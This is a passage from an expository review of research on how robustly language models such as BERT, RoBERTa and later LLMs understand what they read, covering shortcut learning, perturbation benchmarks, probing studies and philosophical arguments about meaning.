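A study of natural language inference offers another explanation for why encoders and later models make similar errors. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MNLI, which contains sentences that crowdworkers wrote in the ordinary way, and from ANLI, which contains sentences that people wrote to fool a model. RoBERTa kept 72% of its margin above chance on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. The seven large language models that answered without reasoning also kept more on MNLI (36% to 70%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both datasets.

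The large models might have memorized MNLI during training, so the researchers built new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some items imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its known cues, such as the word "not" in contradictions. When the nouns were removed, all eight large models kept more of their margin on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). Memorization can't explain this difference, because none of the models could have trained on the items. With the nouns present, the models still got 93% to 98% of the items without cues right. They can therefore use a shortcut when a dataset contains one and also do well without it.

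Memory can affect reading tests in another way, since a model may know the answer before it sees the passage. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as a wrong capital city. When a fluent passage of about 120 tokens replaced the bare statement, the probability of the passage's answer rose in every model, by a median of 0.19. How closely a model follows a passage therefore depends partly on how the passage presents its claim. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model could get credit for remembering an answer that the edited passage no longer supports.

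Encoders have changed too. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which, according to *skLEP* (2025), was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text and accepts up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times BERT's limit. Most passages in reading tests fit within ModernBERT's limit, so researchers no longer need to truncate them or split them into windows.

The evidence on ModernBERT's robustness comes from other tasks. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained it to detect machine-written text, including altered examples in the training data. It handled simple character noise well, but after paraphrasing it detected only about half of the machine-written texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written ones. Paraphrasing changes the style that such a detector relies on, so this is weak evidence of how ModernBERT would answer questions on a reworded passage.

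### Getting easy questions right every time

By late 2026, the best models rarely fail simple questions on a single try, but they are less reliable across repeated tries and small changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants, which rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of an image. The right answer may differ between variants, but the task stays the same. The researchers ran 18 models six times each on every prompt.

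Their strictest score estimates how often a model would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If cⱼ is the number of correct runs out of six on prompt j, the score for a family is

Π C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4), multiplied over the four prompts,

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. One wrong run on one prompt cuts the family's score from 1 to 5/15, or a third.

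The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict score. If its errors had been spread randomly across all runs, its strict score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶). Its errors instead cluster on a few prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time.

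Most of these errors have little to do with reading. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved misperceiving an image, for example by miscounting objects. The top nine models reached 83% to 97% on the strict score for text-only families, and 64% to 89% for families with images. In only 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail, which resembles BERT's undersensitivity.

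Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the prompts are not a random sample of easy questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. The selection therefore did not target those 16 directly, but it still favours questions that are difficult for language models.

The comparison with people is also less one-sided than the title suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Nobody tested people on the variants or on repeated tries. A person who made independent errors at this rate would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time, though people's errors probably cluster too.

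Models from different companies often failed on the same prompt. In one family of four prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant. That variant produced 78 wrong runs, and the other three prompts together produced 11. The researchers had checked that the variant was clear and followed the same logic as the others. As with the Wikipedia edits, it may have been harder for many models.

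## Whether failures under perturbation show a lack of understanding

Some researchers have concluded from failures like these that language models don't understand what they read. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, quotes a 2021 paper by Bender and three co-authors, which cites low scores on adversarial test sets to argue that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in systems built on such models. The argument runs as follows:

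1. A reader who understands a passage keeps the right answer when a change to the text leaves that answer right.
2. The model does not keep it.
3. Therefore the model does not understand the passage.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true of the same changes. A similar argument about undersensitivity rests on the premise that a reader who understands drops an answer when a change makes it wrong. Most of the objections below apply to both arguments.

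### Readers who understand also make mistakes

The first premise is false if it allows no exceptions, because people who can read also lost a few points on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. The premise has to be that readers who understand usually keep the right answer, which makes the argument probabilistic.

Suppose a reader who understands gets 10% of altered items wrong, and one who relies on a shortcut gets 40% wrong. The second reader is four times as likely to miss any one item, so a single error is fairly weak evidence of a shortcut. Four errors in ten independent items are about 22 times as likely from the second reader (4⁴ × (0.6/0.9)⁶). How strongly a model's errors suggest a lack of understanding therefore depends on how often people err on the same items, which many of the experiments did not measure.

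Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A student who knows the subject may fail a test because of nerves, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often doubt that a language model's good score shows competence, but rarely doubt that a bad score shows its absence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises a similar concern about researchers who discount people's slips but not those of models.

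Millière and Rathkopf describe several "auxiliary factors" that can lower a score without being part of the ability under test. One is the form of the question. Models often do worse when asked to choose the better of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" than when researchers compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. Another is unequal preparation. People outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

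*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that a model's competence is naturally judged by its probabilities, and its performance by its prompted answers. A rough parallel is a BERT model that ranks the correct answer second, after a distractor. The model has some of the information it needs, even though its answer is wrong.

This defence could excuse any failure if researchers could call every cause auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ask whether the cause lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. By that test, a misspelling is a plausible auxiliary factor for BERT, because it changes the tokens before the network processes anything. A distractor sentence isn't a plausible one, because telling whether a sentence is about the right company is part of reading the passage.

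Failures on unreadable options are harder to interpret. These options look like nothing in the training data, so a model that chooses one may only lack training in rejecting gibberish. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) sets a stricter standard, requiring a competent system to handle any unfamiliar text that a competent person could handle. But the paper's own altered items are readable, which makes failures on them easier to interpret, because strange text can't be the cause.

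### Which models fail, and how often

The second premise is about a particular model, but writers often extend it to all neural networks. Bowman objects to papers that cite Jia and Liang's 2017 results as evidence of a limit of current systems. The best model in that study scored 50% F1 with AddOneSent's distractors. The smaller BERT later scored 72%, and an XLNet model of similar size scored 77%. Bowman also randomly sampled ten analysis papers on pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after summer 2019, and five tested only BERT.

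XLNet scored 89% without the distractors, so it lost 12 points. It still kept its right answer on most questions, and the second premise is therefore false for those. Anyone who argues from the remaining questions has to explain why they should count for more than the others.

Low scores on some test sets are also uninformative because of how the questions were chosen. If people keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, that model will score 0%, however good it is. Bowman points out that the same method could produce a test on which a careful person scores 0%, because people sometimes disagree with the majority answer. This objection doesn't apply to AddOneSent, which chooses its sentences without running a model.

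### What the failure is a failure of

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion treats understanding as all or nothing. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) reject this view in *Understanding Large Language Models* because such abilities vary by degree among people too.

One case is a 2023 experiment by Ullman on theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed this test but failed when the bag was transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. Other researchers later found that many of the errors occurred instead because the models hadn't worked out that a person can see into a transparent bag. Stating this in the story removed many of the errors.

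Failures in reading tests need the same kind of diagnosis. A model that confuses ABC with NBC in a distractor sentence has failed to use the difference between the two names, but it may still have understood much of the passage.

The failure may also come from the fine-tuned system rather than the pretrained encoder. For example, Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci found that BERT scored 77.2% F1 on CoQA questions with numerical answers, but only 41.9% when the answer was a number from 1 to 5. Those questions often require counting. One passage lists "a poor man Ti, his son Dicky and their alien dog CJ7", and the question asks how many characters there are. The model answers by marking a span of text, and the word "three" isn't in the list, so it would fail even if the encoder represented the three characters perfectly.

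### What BERT encodes about grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) looked for such information inside the encoder by studying the 144 attention heads of the smaller BERT before any fine-tuning. They treated each head as a simple classifier that links a word to whichever other word gets the most attention, and compared these links with the grammatical relations that linguists had marked in newspaper text.

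| Relation | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| "The", "a" and similar words to their noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The last column shows the score for always choosing the word a fixed number of places away. Some of the best head's lead over this score could be due to chance, since it was picked from 144, but chance can't explain a lead of 47 points on direct objects. On other relations the best head has little or no lead, and no single head does well on grammar as a whole. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on all the heads together, with word vectors added, it linked 77% of words correctly.

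One head also tracked coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, as "Obama" and "he" might. It linked 65% of expressions to an earlier mention of the same thing, compared with 52% for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69% for a hand-written set of rules.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked where in the network such information becomes available. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict labels from its vectors. Each probe could use the layers up to some layer ℓ, so the gain from one more layer was

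Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1).

The average layer at which a task becomes solvable is then

Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), summed over the layers from 1 up.

If a probe gained 10 points at layer 2 and 5 points at layer 8, the average layer, weighted by these gains, would be 4. In the larger BERT model, information about parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations, who did what to whom, and coreference.

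The order could differ for individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers, they identified it as the thing being "smoked" and then changed the label to an organisation, here a sports team. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that BERT only matches words. But Tenney and colleagues found that probes could label many examples correctly from the early layers, which they attribute to shortcuts in the probing tasks.

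### Information that is present but unused

A probe can show that BERT's vectors contain information, but not that BERT uses it to answer questions. Tenney and colleagues make this point about their own results. Similarly, high attention to a token doesn't necessarily mean that BERT relies on it. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token, yet small changes to that attention hardly affect BERT's output.

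To test for use, researchers can remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this method and found that a high probing score doesn't mean that the model uses the information for its main task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test for a property such as grammar:

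1. A probe can find the property in the model's vectors.
2. The model predicts words less well after researchers remove the property.
3. This drop is larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information.
4. Putting the property back restores most of the performance.

The third step is needed because any damage to the vectors might lower the score.

Researchers can also strengthen encoded information. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much later model than BERT. Its developers had found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised this activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. The pattern they had detected therefore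 also affects what the model writes.

The probing results show that BERT's encoder represents some grammar, but they don't show that a model fine-tuned on SQuAD uses grammar to choose its answers.

### A robust model that understands nothing

Robustness to perturbation doesn't prove that a model understands what it reads. A model that ignored the question and always returned the first date in the passage would keep the same score after typos, paraphrases or a distractor sentence added at the end of the passage. It would therefore be more robust than BERT, even if nearly all its answers were wrong.

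Requiring high accuracy as well rules out this example but not others. A model that abstains whenever "never" appears can do very well on negated questions if nearly all of them are unanswerable. Beckmann and Queloz mention a more extreme case, the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. It would be both accurate and robust if its table covered every test item and every altered version.

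No real model could store such a table for all possible questions. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten tokens. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, more than 10²⁰ would remain, and the smaller BERT has only about 110 million parameters. Success on a wide range of new items must therefore come from something more general than a table. That could still be a set of shortcuts, which is another reason to test for both oversensitivity and undersensitivity.

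### The right answer for the right reasons

Ray Choudhury and colleagues turn this into a definition. A system has human-level competence at a task if it meets three conditions:

- it performs the task correctly;
- it relies mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant;
- it does so consistently when the text changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a competent person.

They tested five encoders on two skills, comparison and coreference. To test comparison, they reversed questions such as "Which film came out earlier?" by changing "earlier" to "later". In a harder version, they used comparison words that were not in the fine-tuning data. To test coreference, they edited 100 passages by hand to change whom a pronoun or description referred to, and left the old answer in the text. The table shows F1 for three of the encoders.

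| Model | Comparison, original | Reversed | Reversed, new words | Coreference, original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 99.4% | 98.9% | 77.2% | 92.0% | 70.7% |
| BERT (large) | 98.9% | 93.1% | 68.7% | 86.2% | 50.8% |
| BERT (base) | 98.4% | 91.8% | 58.1% | 82.5% | 39.2% |

The results on reversed questions suggest that the models can compare dates, but the results with new words make this less certain. Each question names two candidates, so choosing between them at random would score about 50%. With new words, the smaller BERT scores little better than that, and RoBERTa loses nearly half of its margin over guessing. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models learned particular words rather than the general principle of comparison. This may be too strong for RoBERTa, which still answers well over half of the questions correctly with words that did not appear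 in its fine-tuning data.

The models did worse on coreference, but their lower scores don't show how they were answering the questions. A program that found the sentence sharing the most words with the question, then picked a name or other item of the right type, scored only 21.5% on ordinary coreference questions. Even the smallest BERT scored 50.9%, so it must have used something better than this one shortcut.

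The second condition, about relevant information, is the hardest to check. Ray Choudhury and colleagues measured the influence of individual words with integrated gradients and with occlusion, which masks a word and records how the answer's score changes. On comparison questions, words had the expected influence in 67.0% of cases for RoBERTa and 16.3% for the smallest BERT when measured with occlusion, but in 33.8% and 86.3% when measured with integrated gradients. The methods rank the models in opposite orders, so at least one of them is a poor guide to what information the models use.

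Millière and Rathkopf warn against requiring a model to work the way people do. A network might learn a general method of addition that no person uses, and it would still be able to add. The definition partly allows for this, because it concerns the information a system uses rather than the steps it takes. It also allows for valid patterns that people haven't noticed, such as an interaction between two drugs, if experts would accept them once they knew about them.

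### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) give a different reason for denying that language models understand language, one that doesn't depend on errors. They argue that a system trained only on form, such as text, cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can reply in place of one of them. Then the other speaker sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't understand the message because it has never come across a coconut.

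Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument if "meaning" is a relation between language and the world outside it, but points out that the argument implies little about behaviour on tasks that use only text. A translation program with a detailed internal model of the world would still lack meaning in this sense if it had built that model from text alone. So BERT's robustness to perturbation, however good or bad, doesn't support or refute their claim. The argument also doesn't apply directly to fine-tuned BERT, which has learned from answers that people marked as well as from text.

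The main objection is to the definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. We would recognise a stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, so the objects we have seen can't determine the concept. On this view the octopus lacks only part of the meaning of "coconut", including what one looks like. Whether a model has the right relations then depends on its internal states, which probing can help to examine.

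Recent papers continue this line of reply. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models trained separately on different kinds of data arrive at similar structures, which weakens the claim that understanding requires sensory experience. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether a match between a model's internal structure and the world's could answer the octopus argument. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the models lack meaning if it is only reference (the things that words pick out), but may have some if it also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense (roughly, the way a word presents its object).

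Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, partly support Bender and Koller with a proof. Let M be the meaning a speaker intends, U the utterance and C the context. The uncertainty about M that remains after hearing U is

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U),

where the first term is the uncertainty that remains even in context, and the second is what the context would resolve. If |M| is the number of possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone satisfies

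p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If there are five possible meanings and the words leave all of them equally likely, the limit is 20%, the same as guessing. More training text can't raise it. When a builder shouts "Slab!", for example, the word alone doesn't say whether to bring the slab or watch out for it.

This limit doesn't explain why BERT fails where people succeed in a reading test. It applies to any reader who has only the words, and the crowdworkers who answered SQuAD questions received the same passages as the models. People could also draw on their experience of the world, but the answer to a well-made question is in the text.

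### Several mechanisms in one model

Most of these arguments assume that a model either has or lacks a single ability. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think this assumption suits people better than language models, in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. They compare a model to a jury that must return one verdict even though its members change every day and leave notes for the next group, some careful and some superficial. A model may therefore answer correctly through poor mechanisms, or incorrectly because other mechanisms outweighed a sound one.

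One proposal is that a model understands something to the extent that it has sound mechanisms for the task, uses them reliably and in the right cases, and produces output that they control. Probing gives evidence mainly about the first requirement, and perturbation tests mainly about the other two. A BERT model that represents the difference between ABC and NBC but takes its answer from the distractor would meet the first requirement but not the last.

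This picture fits the experiment in which Pham and colleagues switched off RoBERTa's word-matching heads. The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing, so other mechanisms probably also contributed to its right answers.
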